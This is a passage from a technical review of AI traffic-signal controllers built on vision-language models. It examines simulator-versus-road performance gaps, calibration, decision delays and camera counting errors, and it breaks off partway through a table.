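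In New York the lead over MaxPressure grew to 20% on one dataset and 15% on the other. Much of this seems to come from the information that junctions share. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, average waiting time on New York 2 rose from 880 seconds to 1,114. The average was 971 seconds with CoLight, which shares information but has no vision-language model. A city could get part of that benefit by connecting its existing controllers.

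Extra written reasoning made little difference. A version of VLALight that always used the slow mode took 263 seconds on Jinan 1, against 267 for the version that chose its mode. Its way of choosing a mode is also rather crude. VLALight used slow reasoning more often as queues grew, but still used it in 39% of decisions when there was no queue.

### Models without traffic training

Most cities could not train a model as Zhang and colleagues did, so it matters that, on this evidence, off-the-shelf models perform badly. With Qwen3.5-27B, the average travel time on Jinan 1 was 720 seconds, 57% longer than with a fixed timer, and on Jinan 2 it was about twice the timer's. In Hangzhou, the model roughly matched the timer on travel time, but vehicles spent longer standing still. In New York, it was 7 to 11% slower than the timer. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the 27B model on all seven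 datasets. VLALight has fewer parameters than either, so training mattered much more than size.

A model could fail at this task by miscounting vehicles or by choosing badly even when the counts are right. Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that miscounting is the more likely problem, since a language model with no traffic training can evidently pick a sensible phase when given the counts. They gave text-only models exact counts from CityFlow. Without traffic training, Qwen3-8B averaged 269 seconds on traffic from Jinan and 311 on traffic from Hangzhou, slightly better than MaxPressure at 273 and 325.

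The comparison is imperfect because the simulators, prompts and models all differ. The software around a model also affects the results. Llama 3.1-8B took 333 seconds in Jinan under LLMLight's set-up and 281 under the cooperative one that Yuan and colleagues built. Running the same untrained VLM once with exact counts and once with video would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

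In one test, a modified VLMLight used a learned policy, Advanced-CoLight, in light traffic and let Qwen3.5-27B, which had not been trained to manage traffic, choose the signal phase in heavy traffic. On New York 1, Advanced-CoLight alone averaged 1,094 seconds, and the combination averaged 1,272. On Jinan 1, the average queue more than doubled, from 163 vehicles to 369. On Hangzhou 1, where traffic was lighter, the combination did about as well as MaxPressure. The original VLMLight uses its language models for emergencies rather than heavy traffic, so these results don't show how well that design works. They do suggest that congestion is a poor reason to hand control to a model that hasn't been trained to manage it.

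Zhang and colleagues compared only models whose weights anyone can download: the two Qwen models and Google's Gemma 4. The largest commercial models might count vehicles better. Until someone publishes a test of those, the results for untrained models apply only to mid-sized open ones.

### What "real-world dataset" means

Both groups describe their data as real-world, but their models were given rendered images of simulated traffic. In this field, "real-world" usually refers to the demand, a list of when each vehicle enters the network and which route it takes. SUMO then moves the vehicles by its own rules, and the renderer draws what a camera would see.

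Researchers take the traffic demand from a recording and simulate the rest, because testing a controller requires traffic that reacts to it. The recording only shows how traffic responded to the signals on the day of filming. If a new controller gives green to a different arm, the recorded cars can't respond.

For VLMLight, cameras filmed each junction for 30 minutes. The learned policy was trained on the first 20 minutes of traffic and tested on the last 10. Such a short test, in conditions similar to those in training, cannot show how a controller would handle a morning peak or the traffic from a football match.

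The published counts for Songdo also look doubtful. They come to 13,445 vehicles in half an hour, or nearly 27,000 an hour through one junction. Each arm has at most five lanes, and Wei and colleagues assumed a rate of 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane. At that rate, two opposite arms could discharge at most 18,000 vehicles an hour, even with a permanent green that kept the other two arms stopped. Demand that high would produce rapidly growing queues, yet the reported average wait is about 40 seconds. The counts may be wrong, or many vehicles may never have entered the simulated road during the test, in which case the averages would leave out some of the worst delay.

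The New York data is less realistic. Its two datasets come from taxi trips, which are only part of Manhattan's traffic and have their own pattern of pick-ups and drop-offs. The network represents the Upper East Side as a grid of 28 by 7 junctions, 300 metres apart. Each junction has four arms with three incoming lanes and its own left-turn phases, whereas most real streets in that area are one-way. VLALight's largest gains over MaxPressure come from this network. They are evidence that it can coordinate many junctions under heavy traffic, but they can't be used to predict how it would perform in Manhattan.

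### What the tests left out

Neither study includes pedestrians. Wang and colleagues list the absence of pedestrians and bicycles among the limitations of their simulator, and Zhang and colleagues' measures cover only vehicles. A controller in these tests can therefore give vehicles all the green time that a real junction would need for people on foot, including those who cross slowly.

The results also don't cover crashes, and neither group counted near-collisions, hard braking or red-light running. A controller could reduce average travel time by making drivers on a quiet side road wait for several minutes, and none of the published measures would show these delays.

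Surprisingly few published results cover unusual events, which are what make a vision-language model attractive for this job. VLMLight's prompts mention unusual conditions, but its published scores cover only general traffic flow and emergency vehicles. VLALight was tested on ordinary traffic. Neither has a published score for a lane blocked by a broken-down van. On Wizwand's *Traffic Signal Control on Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong temporary traffic regulations* (2026), ReasonLight averages 45.6 seconds for all traffic when temporary rules are in force, compared with 50.0 for VLMLight and 50.6 for the learned backbone. ReasonLight therefore improves on the backbone by about 10% in a situation the learned policy was not built for, which is where a VLM ought to help.

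## Whether performance in a simulator carries over to the road

VLMLight and VLALight both learned their routine decisions in the same simulation software later used to test them, so neither study measured how well they work when traffic behaves differently than it did in training. The most systematic evidence on this comes from older learned controllers, which take numbers rather than images as input.

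### Four ways in which a road differs from a simulator

The loss from moving a controller out of its simulator is a subtraction:

gap = metric in deployment − metric in simulation

If a controller averages 90 seconds of travel time in the simulator and 120 on the road, the gap is 30 seconds. For a measure such as travel time, where lower is better, a positive gap means that the controller did worse on the road. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) sort the causes of the gap into four groups, which correspond to the parts of the reinforcement-learning description of a junction.

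An observation gap occurs when the controller's readings don't match the traffic. For example, a detector that covers only the last 20 metres of a lane may report three waiting vehicles when there are nine. Faulty readings are common. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. A VLM can also create an observation gap by misreading a camera image.

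An action gap occurs when a junction doesn't carry out the controller's decision as expected. For example, the controller may select green for north–south traffic when the countdown shown to east–west drivers still has 20 seconds left, so the change comes 20 seconds late. The signal program may also not allow a jump to the selected phase, in which case the decision has no effect.

With a transition gap, the junction carries out the decision but the traffic responds differently. In the benchmark's normal setting, cars accelerate at 2.6 metres per second squared. In its rain setting they manage 0.75, and in snow 0.5. The time a car needs to cover a distance d from rest at acceleration a is

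time = √(2d / a)

so the first 20 metres take 3.9 seconds normally, 7.3 in rain and 8.9 in snow. A ten-second green that clears a short queue in the simulator may leave half of it behind on a wet day.

A reward gap means that the city judges the controller by something other than what it learned to improve. A controller that learned to shorten queues may do badly on carbon dioxide, near-collisions or fairness to a quiet side street. Subtraction doesn't work here, because the training simulator can't calculate the city's score. Al Rafi and colleagues instead train an "oracle" directly on the city's objective and report how far the ordinary controller falls short of it:

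regret = oracle's score − controller's score

### How Sim2Signal works

Sim2Signal trained controllers in CityFlow and tested them in SUMO, which stood in for real roads. Al Rafi and colleagues first matched the two simulators as closely as they could, then changed one thing at a time in SUMO so that they could attribute any loss in performance to that change.

The study used ten road networks, two each from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. In each place, one network was a single junction and the other had 3 to 16 junctions. The two base controllers were DQN, which learns to estimate the long-run value of each phase, and PressLight, which combines reinforcement learning with the idea behind MaxPressure. Of the 33 settings, 16 corrupted the readings, 4 delayed the signals, 5 restricted the order of phases, 4 changed how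 people drive and 4 changed the objective. With 18 repair methods, this came to 3,760 runs.

Domain randomization, one of two fixes for the gap between simulator and road that come up often in this field, varies the simulator during training and needs no data from the road. Each simulated hour might have a different acceleration, following distance or detector range, so the controller has to learn a policy that works for all of them.

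Grounded action transformation needs recordings from real roads, which train a model to predict what each signal decision does there. A second model finds the decision that would have the most similar effect in the simulator. During training, the simulator carries out that decision instead of the one the controller chose. For example, if ten seconds of green barely shortens a queue in the rain, the simulator runs a phase that barely shortens the simulated queue. The controller therefore learns from effects close to those its choices would have on the road.

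Many of these repairs come from robotics. Chen and colleagues point out that robots in such experiments usually work in highly controlled surroundings and rarely interact with others, whereas a junction has changing conditions and many road users. This is one reason a repair that works for a robot arm may not work for traffic lights.

### Every gap hurt, and some could be repaired

Controllers that moved to SUMO without any correction lost performance under all four kinds of gap. Delayed signals had the largest typical effect, and restricted phases had one of the smallest. Among the faulty readings, a short detection range reduced performance the most.

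Some controllers failed completely, which the typical loss does not show. At the single Bullhead City junction, DQN averaged 127 seconds in SUMO under normal conditions. In rain it averaged 2,147 seconds, and only 95 vehicles got through in an hour, compared with about 1,300 after a repair. PressLight, which did just as well in normal conditions, averaged 141 seconds in the same rain. But when its detectors covered only 10 metres, it averaged 1,683 seconds at that junction. An engineer could not have predicted from their results in normal conditions when each controller would fail.

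The delay problem was largely fixable, and the fixes that worked predict what the queues will be when the signal changes. In the crossroads example, with 8 vehicles waiting to the north, 5 to the south, 9 to the east and 2 to the west, north–south has the larger total, 13 against 11. Suppose north–south already has the green and any new decision takes effect in 20 seconds. If each arm has one lane that discharges a vehicle every two seconds, both of those queues will be gone by then. A controller that acts on the current count would extend the north–south green for an empty road, while one that predicts the queues would switch to east–west.

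A controller that was trained with the delay but still acted on the current queues recovered much less of the lost performance. The predictive methods were all set up for a 20-second delay, but they still removed most of the loss when the true delay was as long as 60 seconds.

The performance lost to restricted phases could also largely be recovered. Domain randomization and the grounding methods all helped, and each worked better with an action mask, which removes forbidden phases from the controller's choices. With the mask, the junction uses the controller's highest-ranked permitted phase rather than dropping a forbidden request and staying in the current phase.

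For the other three kinds of gap, no repair worked everywhere. The table shows the average travel time under DQN, in seconds, on one network from each place when the detectors make random counting errors with a standard deviation of 5. "Reconstruction" is a neural network that estimates the true readings from the corrupted ones.

| Network | DQN, no errors | DQN, no repair | Domain randomization | Reconstruction | MaxPressure with errors | Fixed timer |
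|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 127 | 1,107 | 142 | 140 | 130 | 183 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 junction | 36 | 40 | 95 | 52 | 46 | 54 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 71 | 76 | 116 | 78 | 105 | 169 |
| Tempe, 16 junctions | 82 | 130 | 152 | 99 | 93 | 133 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 359 | 511 | 706 | 411 | 378 | 559 |

Domain randomization recovered performance at the Bullhead City junction but reduced it on the other four networks. Ingolstadt had lost almost no performance to begin with, and both methods made it worse. Across the benchmark, congested networks tended to lose the most performance and to benefit the most from attempts to restore it.

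Repairs meant to help controllers carry over from the simulator to the road could make them much worse. On the seven-junction Ingolstadt network with a 10-metre detection range, PressLight's time rose from 96 seconds without repair to 934 seconds after domain randomization. When lorries and loaded cars slowed the traffic on the Cologne network, grounded action transformation raised DQN's average from 250 seconds to 407, while a newer version that shares information between junctions cut it to 129.

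MaxPressure performed well despite random counting errors but badly with dead detectors, which the benchmark models as stuck at zero. On the Cologne network, giving each lane's detector a 5% chance of failure raised MaxPressure's average to 1,257 seconds, against 169 for a fixed timer. A lane that always looks empty may never get a green. Real loop detectors normally fail by calling for green continuously, so this result probably exaggerates the danger, but it does show how much MaxPressure depends on working detectors.

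Al Rafi and colleagues found no existing repairs for the reward gap, so they built three. Two made the controller perform worse than it did with no repair. The third, which estimates the city's priorities from trial runs and retrains the controller to match them, improved performance. However, its design gave it an advantage, because it could always fall back on the original controller if retraining failed.

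They also found a flaw in their own fairness score. The score compared how many vehicles had left each arm of the junction, so a gridlocked junction scored better than a fair one because every arm was equally stuck. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time. A city that writes its own objective for a learned controller could easily make the same mistake.

### Why it helps to estimate what has changed

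The most successful repairs tended to estimate what had changed, such as the true count behind a noisy reading or the queue at the time of a delayed signal. Methods that trained the controller to be insensitive to the change usually recovered less performance.

The likely reason is that a controller made less sensitive to its detectors loses useful information. If a detector reports 14 vehicles and often errs by five in either direction, 14 is still good evidence that the lane is busy. A less sensitive controller will respond less to a real queue, and in the extreme case it becomes a fixed timer. Estimating the true count uses the detector's reading while correcting for its error. For instance, the estimate can take into account that a lane with three vehicles ten seconds ago is unlikely to have 14 now.

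At the error level in the table, reconstruction clearly shortened DQN's travel times on seven of the ten networks, while domain randomization did so on only three. But when driving behaviour changed, estimating the new behaviour and training on a wide range of behaviours worked about equally well. When phases were restricted, domain randomization plus an action mask worked best.

The results also somewhat overstate how well repaired controllers performed, except those for the reward gap, which follow a different rule. Each of the others is the average of the five best versions from up to 100 trials on the stand-in road. A city would have to run many of the worse versions on live traffic to find those five. Some repairs did harm even when only the five best versions were counted.

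### What this means for vision-language models

Sim2Signal tested no VLM, so its results don't show how much performance one would lose. It also left out pedestrians and changed only one kind of condition at a time, whereas a real junction on a wet evening would probably combine a short camera view, slow drivers and restricted phases. It used a single random seed, which matters because chance can decide whether a junction close to gridlock jams. Above all, SUMO and CityFlow are much more like each other than either is like a real street.

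Differences between simulated and real traffic affect the two VLM systems in different ways. The models that handle emergencies in Wang and colleagues' VLMLight were not trained on simulated traffic, so they have not learned patterns specific to simulated driving. VLALight learned from queues in SUMO which green phase works best. If real queues clear more slowly, it could choose the wrong phase even when it counts every vehicle correctly.

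*BEVLight* (2026) comes closest to a road test of a simulator-trained controller that works from images. Its controller is a small vision model that scores the permitted phases using overhead drone images. It produces no text, so it isn't a VLM. Without further training, it ran on recorded drone footage of four real junctions in Songdo. In one recording, it favoured north–south once the east–west traffic had cleared, as a person would.

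That is encouraging because the controller had learned only from simulated scenes. But recorded cars can't respond to a new controller, so the footage can't show whether its choices would have shortened queues. The published result is also a set of plausible examples, with no measurement of the gap between performance in simulation and on the road.

### What it means to calibrate a simulator

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its output matches measurements. Engineers usually start by comparing demand, meaning how many vehicles enter and where they turn, with counts from loop detectors or video. They then adjust how simulated drivers accelerate, follow other vehicles and change lanes until travel times, speeds or queue lengths also match. Finally, they validate the simulator by checking it against data they did not use for calibration, such as traffic on another day.

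VLMLight's traffic demand came from video, but Wang and colleagues drew vehicle speeds from a bell-shaped distribution around 10 metres per second, which they describe as typical of urban traffic. Those speeds don't show that simulated drivers in Songdo leave a queue as quickly as real ones do.

Sim2Signal shows that even two simulators can be hard to match. Al Rafi and colleagues matched SUMO to CityFlow, not to field data, on average travel time and the number of vehicles served, and travel times still differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds. Those differences are small next to the failures described above, but at the single Cologne junction, average travel time under DQN was 42 seconds in one simulator and 55 in the other, a difference of about 30%. VLALight's lead over MaxPressure in Jinan and Hangzhou was only 1 to 4%. That lead would survive an error that slowed every controller equally, but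 we can't assume that simulator errors do so.

The single Hangzhou junction, where the match was closest, shows why. The table gives average travel times in seconds. The CityFlow figures for MaxPressure and the fixed timer are calculated from the published gaps.

| Controller | CityFlow | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 114 | 114 |
| MaxPressure | 292 | 107 |
| Fixed timer | 552 | 277 |

The two simulators give almost identical results for DQN, the controller that Al Rafi and colleagues used to match them. Their results differ by a factor of two for the fixed timer and by more than that for MaxPressure. DQN looks far better than MaxPressure in CityFlow but slightly worse in SUMO, even though MaxPressure's detectors covered only 100 metres in the SUMO run. These are single runs, and Al Rafi and colleagues warn that they did not calibrate the simulators for the two conventional controllers. A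 city can likewise match a simulator to the traffic under its existing signals, but a new controller creates queues in places and at times that the measurements did not cover.

Matched travel times are even weaker evidence about safety. Quite different driving can produce the same average travel time, because slower acceleration and shorter following distances partly cancel out. In Sim2Signal's normal setting, cars stop half a metre behind the car in front. For domain randomization, it uses distances centred on 2.9 metres, based partly on roadside radar recordings. A half-metre gap may be harmless when calculating average travel time, but it makes a count of near-collisions hard to trust.

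SUMO also prevents crashes by design and turns them into emergency stops. To measure safety, Al Rafi and colleagues therefore count short times to collision:

time to collision = distance to the car in front / difference in speed

A car travelling at 13.9 metres per second, 12 metres behind one travelling at 5, would hit it in 12 / 8.9 = 1.35 seconds if neither changed speed. This counts as a conflict because it is below the study's limit of 1.5 seconds. The count covers only cars following one another, so it leaves out a car turning left across oncoming traffic, however close it comes to a collision. To validate such numbers, engineers would need the paths of individual vehicles at the real junction, from radar or video, under both the old controller and the new one.

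### The traffic that waits while the model thinks

The delay between seeing the traffic and acting on it is one part of the gap between simulator and road that VLM researchers could measure in simulation. VLMLight's emergency branch takes 11.48 seconds at Songdo, even with five Nvidia A100 processors. A vehicle travelling at the speed limit in its simulator, 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), covers about 160 metres in that time. It covers about 55 metres in 3.9 seconds, the average that Zhang and colleagues report for VLALight.

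VLMLight's published algorithm leaves out the ambulance's movement while the models run. It takes the pictures, runs the models and carries out the decision before advancing the simulated clock, so every decision uses an up-to-date picture.

VLMLight has at most 10 seconds to decide whether to end a green light, rather than the 13 that Wang and colleagues count on (10 seconds of green plus 3 of yellow). The controller can't go back to green once it shows yellow, so it needs the answer before then. Even if the system takes its pictures the moment the green begins, the answer arrives 1.5 seconds late. Holding the green until the answer arrives has little effect, so the delay needn't stop VLMLight from running.

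The larger problem is that the image is out of date by the time the light changes. If the decision takes 11.48 seconds and the yellow lasts 3, an ambulance travelling at the speed limit would have to be visible about 200 metres away for its light to turn green as it arrives. Al Rafi and colleagues put the range of ordinary video detectors at about 60 metres. A VLM may recognise an ambulance from farther away than a detector can count cars, but at 200 metres the ambulance would be a small part of the image and might be hidden behind a bus.

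The delay could therefore cancel much of VLMLight's advantage. In the Songdo simulation, emergency vehicles waited 14.6 seconds less under VLMLight than under the best conventional learned controller. If each vehicle had to wait another 11.5 seconds for the decision, the gain would shrink to about 3 seconds. This is a worst case, since some vehicles would already have a green light and others would be visible early enough for the decision to be made before they arrived.

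The delay affects ordinary traffic less. The first two steps, reading the images and choosing a branch, take 5.9 seconds at Songdo and come before every decision, including routine ones, but the routine policy uses detector readings and could take fresh ones after those steps. VLALight's delay is also easier to manage, because its greens last a fixed 25 seconds and it could capture its video about four seconds before each green ends. About two more vehicles would leave a green lane in that time, which would rarely change the best choice.

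The delays in Sim2Signal came from countdowns at the signals and lasted 20 to 60 seconds, so they aren't comparable with these. The controller there made a decision every ten seconds, which left two to six decisions waiting to take effect at any time. Delay did the most damage in Sim2Signal, but we can't tell from that result how much harm a delay of 4 or 11 seconds would do. The same remedy may still work, since a VLM could also base its choice on a forecast of the queues at the moment the signal changes.

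Better hardware and smaller models will shorten the delay. *BEVLight* reports 8.59 milliseconds per decision on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, more than a thousand times faster than VLMLight's emergency branch, although it handles a much narrower task. In the meantime, researchers could let the simulated clock run while the model works, with only a small change to the software.

### An experiment that would settle the question

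A fair test would compare the VLM with the controller already in place, both in a simulator and on the road. In a hypothetical case, the existing actuated controller averages 60 seconds of delay in the simulator and the VLM averages 50. On the road, they average 70 and 66. The VLM's delay rose by 16 seconds, but the existing controller's also rose by 10, perhaps because real drivers start more slowly. The city cares about the VLM's lead over the existing controller, which fell from 10 seconds to 4.

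The researchers would first build a simulated copy of a real junction, including its pedestrians, and calibrate it under the existing signals. They would then check it against traffic on other days, and again after changing the junction's timing plan. A copy that couldn't predict the effect of that change couldn't be trusted to predict the effect of a VLM. Next, they would fix the VLM's weights and instructions and run it in the copy, with simulated traffic still moving while the VLM computes. They would publish the VLM's predicted advantage before going further.

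The next step would be shadow running at the junction. The researchers would give the model real camera images, rendered images of the same traffic at the same moments, and counts made by people. If the model chooses different phases from the real and rendered images, the problem is in how it interprets the images. If it chooses the same phases from all three inputs, any later loss in performance must come from the delay, the signal equipment or the way real traffic responds. A hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects a real signal controller to simulated traffic, could rule out the equipment.

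Finally, the VLM and the existing controller would run the signals in randomly alternating periods, with the usual safety equipment in place. The researchers would compare the VLM's measured lead with the published prediction, and compare near-collisions and the longest waits under the two controllers. The trial would need several junctions, including some that are congested on most days and some that are rarely busy, because losses in Sim2Signal varied widely from network to network.

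## Whether the models read real traffic video correctly

One source of the observation gap is a vision-language model misreading its camera images. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both judged their systems by traffic results, and neither group reports how often its model counted vehicles correctly or recognised an ambulance, even in rendered images. Traffic results can miss these errors because a wrong count often leads to the right signal phase. If 9 vehicles wait on one road and 6 on the other, a model that counts 14 and 2 still gives green to the longer queue.

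### What a roadside camera adds to the picture

Simulated video shows vehicles with clean edges in lighting that the designers chose, while real video has flaws that cause different kinds of mistakes. Raindrops on the camera housing blur part of the view, and a wet road reflects headlights that a model might count as extra vehicles. A low sun can wash out one approach at the same time every morning. At night a car may appear as little more than two bright spots, and the longer exposure blurs anything that moves. Dirt on the lens hides the same patch of road until someone cleans it off.

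Video compression also discards fine detail, which may include the markings that distinguish an ambulance from a white van. If the connection fails, the picture may freeze on an empty road, and the software could miss vehicles that arrive afterward. Wind can shake the camera pole, or an operator can turn the camera, so that a lane is no longer where the software expects it. Real roads also carry trailers, farm vehicles and local ambulance designs that the renderer does not include.

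Occlusion, in which one vehicle hides another, depends heavily on the height of the camera. For a camera looking down a queue with a lorry in it:

hidden length = d × (lorry height − car height) / (camera height − lorry height)

Suppose the back of a lorry is 30 metres from the camera, the lorry is 4 metres tall and the cars behind it are 1.5 metres tall. A camera 8 metres up cannot see any part of a car in the first 19 metres behind the lorry. For a camera 6 metres up, the hidden stretch is about 38 metres. If each queuing car takes up 7 metres, the lorry hides two cars from the higher camera and five from the lower one. A renderer reproduces this effect correctly, but only if the simulated traffic includes lorries and the simulated camera is at the right height.

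Distance is a problem even in a clear picture because faraway vehicles cover few pixels. VLALight uses frames of 512 by 960 pixels. If the longer side is horizontal and the lens covers 60 degrees across, a car 1.8 metres wide appears about 30 pixels wide at 50 metres and only 7 or 8 at 200 metres.

The spacing of the frames matters too, because VLALight has to tell stopped vehicles from moving ones. Its published prompt describes six frames taken five seconds apart, although a worked case in the same paper gives the interval as one second. At 50 km/h a car covers about 70 metres in five seconds. By the next frame a similar car may have taken its place, so steadily moving traffic could look like a standing queue.

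### What the simulators can draw

VLMLight's simulator lacked varied weather and lighting. Several of its developers later worked on TranSimHub (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the platform that Zhang and colleagues used for VLALight. TranSimHub can render a junction in clear daylight, at dusk, in rain and in fog. It also simulates pedestrians and can add collisions, barriers, fallen trees and emergency vehicles.

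TranSimHub can render rain, and its paper calls its colour images photorealistic, but the paper describes no night scenes, glare, dirty lenses, compression or camera shake, and it doesn't compare the images with real footage. Zhang and colleagues mention no weather or lighting settings in their tests of VLALight, so there is no sign that they tested it even in simulated rain.

A major advantage of rendered video is that the simulator tracks the exact position of every vehicle. TranSimHub also lets a researcher change one condition at a time, so the same 30 seconds of traffic could be shown in sunshine and then in rain. If a model's counts got worse in rendered rain, a city could expect them to get worse in real rain too. Good counts would be less informative, because the rendering may leave out raindrops on the camera lens.

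Wang and colleagues had both real video and rendered versions of VLMLight's three junctions, but they report no test in which the VLM described the real video. Such a test would be a first comparison with reality and should need no new equipment, and people could check the VLM's descriptions against the video.

### Results from fixed cameras

*ExpressMind* (2026) presents a model trained for expressway operation. The evaluation used 670 expressway surveillance videos to test scene understanding and 200 selected incident videos to test incident detection and analysis. On the incident videos, the model clearly outperformed Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose VLM. Its reported accuracy and recall exceed 90% on every task, including abnormal parking, pedestrians on the carriageway, congestion and extreme weather.

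Recall is the share of real incidents that the model finds, so a model with 90% recall misses one in ten. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right. Neither measures the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary clips that the model wrongly flags, and a set of selected incident videos is poorly suited to measuring it.

In a hypothetical control room, a model checks one clip a minute from each of 200 cameras, or 12,000 clips an hour, and two of those clips show real incidents. If the model finds 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary clips, it will usually catch both incidents, but it will also raise about 120 false alarms an hour, even though its accuracy is 99%. An operator who gets two false alarms a minute will soon stop looking at the alarms, so high recall is of little use without a very low false-alarm rate.

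Video of a junction is also much harder to interpret than video of an expressway. A stationary car on an expressway is nearly always a problem, but one at a junction is usually waiting for a green light, so a model has to work out from the signals and the surrounding traffic whether it has broken down.

Other tests on real footage measure abilities less closely related to signal control. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (2025), a review, lists a system that finds tracked vehicles from written descriptions. It reached a mean reciprocal rank of 81.79% on the CityFlow-NL data, which is unrelated to the CityFlow simulator. This measure averages 1 divided by the right vehicle's position in the system's list, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. The result suggests that software can match words such as "white van turning left" to a vehicle on film.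 But the system starts from vehicles that a tracker has already found, so the score leaves out any that the tracker missed.

For signal control, the evidence lacks a measure of how accurately models count the vehicles in each lane from a junction camera. A correct total for the whole picture is not enough. Suppose 7 vehicles are waiting to go straight on and 3 to turn left, but a model counts 4 and 6. Its total of 10 is correct, but it would choose the left-turn phase when more vehicles are waiting to go straight on. *OmniTraffic* (2026) includes questions that test counting by lane, such as how many vehicles are in the second incoming lane from the left. To answer, a model must recognise the vehicles, know which lanes lead into the junction and assign each vehicle to the right lane.

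### Emergency vehicles

VLMLight offers only indirect evidence on whether models recognize ambulances and fire engines, all of it from rendered images. When Wang and colleagues replaced the VLM with the older LLaVA-7B, emergency vehicles at Songdo took an average of 80.5 seconds instead of 49.9. With the larger LLaVA-13B, they took 60.9 seconds. These delays suggest that the LLaVA models missed some emergency vehicles, but the experiment did not count how many.

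Travel time for all vehicles also rose, to 95.3 seconds with LLaVA-7B and 92.0 seconds with LLaVA-13B. Missing an ambulance leaves more decisions to the routine policy, so misses alone would not explain the increase. These models probably also reported ambulances that were not there.

The instruction to report only clearly visible special vehicles should reduce false alarms but increase misses, particularly at night or when the vehicles are far away. A city would want to choose that balance itself, so it needs the rates of both errors.

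### Why dashboard results don't transfer

Many tests of VLMs on road scenes use cameras inside vehicles, which are low and moving and mostly show the nearest traffic. A junction camera looks down on a whole approach, where the queue may stretch into the distance. One advantage of the fixed camera is that its background hardly changes, so an engineer can mark the lanes once.

*RoadBench* (2025) includes a test of counting lanes from a first-person view. Counting the vehicles in each lane is a different skill, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can measure queues. The test usefully compares models with a rule that always answers "two lanes". A traffic-counting test should include a similar baseline, because a model that always gives the usual queue length for that time of day can look accurate without reading the picture.

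Some tests mix footage from the two kinds of camera. The review lists two entries in a 2024 competition for describing traffic-safety video, one placed second with a score of 32.89 and the other ninth with 22.74. Their data combined the Woven Traffic Safety collection with part of BDD100K, a large set of dashboard videos. The scores rate written descriptions, so they can't be converted into a count of missed or invented vehicles. The ninth-placed system did best when it included a component for motion blur, a result that is also relevant to roadside cameras.

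### A detector that passes counts to a language model

A system can read traffic video without a VLM. In *Incorporating vision-based artificial intelligence and large language model for smart traffic light control*, Yao, Li and colleagues used YOLOv11, a program that draws a box around each vehicle and labels it as a car or an emergency vehicle. Software assigns each box to a signal phase by its position, and GPT-4 uses the resulting figures to choose the next phase.

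The detector scored 99.1% for cars and 96.5% for emergency vehicles on its test images. These are values of mAP50, a measure that combines missed and false detections over a range of confidence settings. It counts a detection as correct if

overlap = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

is at least 0.5, where one box is the detector's and the other is the true outline. In operation the system accepts any detection with a confidence of at least 0.4. A lower threshold would find more vehicles and let in more false ones. The mAP50 score covers the whole range, so it doesn't reveal how many of each error occur at 0.4.

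The scores also come from an easy test. The pictures were SUMO screenshots from directly above, with ordinary cars in yellow and emergency vehicles in red, so the detector could tell them apart by colour. The paper reports only 200 screenshots, but the training, validation and test sets it lists (180, 20 and 20) add up to 220. The emergency-vehicle score was 91.9% on the validation images, nearly five points lower than on the test images, which is unsurprising with sets this small. The paper shows a labelled picture of a real junction from an existing dataset but reports no test of the detector on such pictures.

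Yao and colleagues assume a steady camera above the junction that sees every approach. They acknowledge that cities mostly have surveillance cameras looking from an angle. This matters because their controller uses the distance of each vehicle from the stop line:

urgency of a phase = sum of (weight / distance to the stop line)

A car has a weight of 1 and an emergency vehicle a weight of 10. An ambulance 50 metres away therefore adds 10 / 50 = 0.2, as much as two cars at 10 metres, but only 0.02 if the detector mistakes it for a car. If the detector mistakes a red lorry 20 metres away for a fire engine, the lorry counts as much as ten cars at that distance.

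Small errors in position can matter even more. A car 2 metres from the line adds 0.5 and one at 4 metres adds 0.25, so wrongly placing the first car at 4 metres changes the result about as much as missing twelve cars at 50 metres. Software can measure these distances directly in an image taken from straight above. If the camera is on a roadside pole, the software also needs its exact angle, which changes whenever the camera moves.

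### Which errors each design exposes

The detector records a box, a type and a confidence score for each vehicle it finds, so an engineer can lay the boxes over the video and see which vehicles it missed. The engineer can also use this record to tell reading errors from bad decisions. When Yao and colleagues kept the detector but replaced GPT-4 with the small Qwen2.5-7B, the average wait at a three-arm junction rose from 7 to 187 seconds, so the fault lay in the decision step.

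The detector reports only the vehicle types on its list, so the language model that receives its counts gets no information about anything else. If a tree lies across two lanes, the model receives a low vehicle count without the reason for it. A police officer waving traffic through a red light is also missing from the model's input.

The system also has a backup reinforcement-learning controller that takes over if the language model gives an unusable answer. But the backup relies on lane occupancy calculated from the same detections, so if glare makes the detector miss a queue, neither controller will have data on it.

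VLALight writes down its counts before it chooses a phase, so people can check its reading in the same way. Zhang and colleagues kept training the model on counting during reinforcement learning so that it wouldn't lose that skill while learning to control traffic. Unlike the detector's boxes, its counts don't show which vehicles it included, and they have no confidence score. The prompt calls for a number for every controlled movement at the junction and includes no option for reporting a blocked view. If the model cannot see a lane, it must therefore guess, and the decision step treats the guess like any other count.

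VLMLight's written descriptions can mention a fallen tree, and that ability is the strongest reason to use a VLM. The descriptions are harder to score for accuracy, because people can disagree about whether congestion is "moderate". A fluent sentence about an ambulance may also be just as convincing when there is no ambulance.

On this evidence, combining a dedicated detector with a VLM makes more sense than using either alone. The detector is fast (12.3 milliseconds per image in Yao and colleagues' test, against 2.6 seconds for VLALight to read its videos) and is the natural choice for counting. The VLM could handle what the detector has no category for.

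### From a counting error to a wrong phase

Suppose that 9 vehicles are waiting for one phase and 6 for another, and the controller gives green to the longer queue. Its two counts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 vehicles. The error in the difference between the counts then has a standard deviation of

√(3² + 3²) = 4.24

The true difference between the queues is 3 vehicles, or 0.71 of that standard deviation. With normally distributed errors, the shorter queue is estimated to be longer, and is therefore chosen, about 24% of the time.

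The table shows how this chance depends on the size of the errors and on how close the contest is.

| True difference between queues | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 3 |
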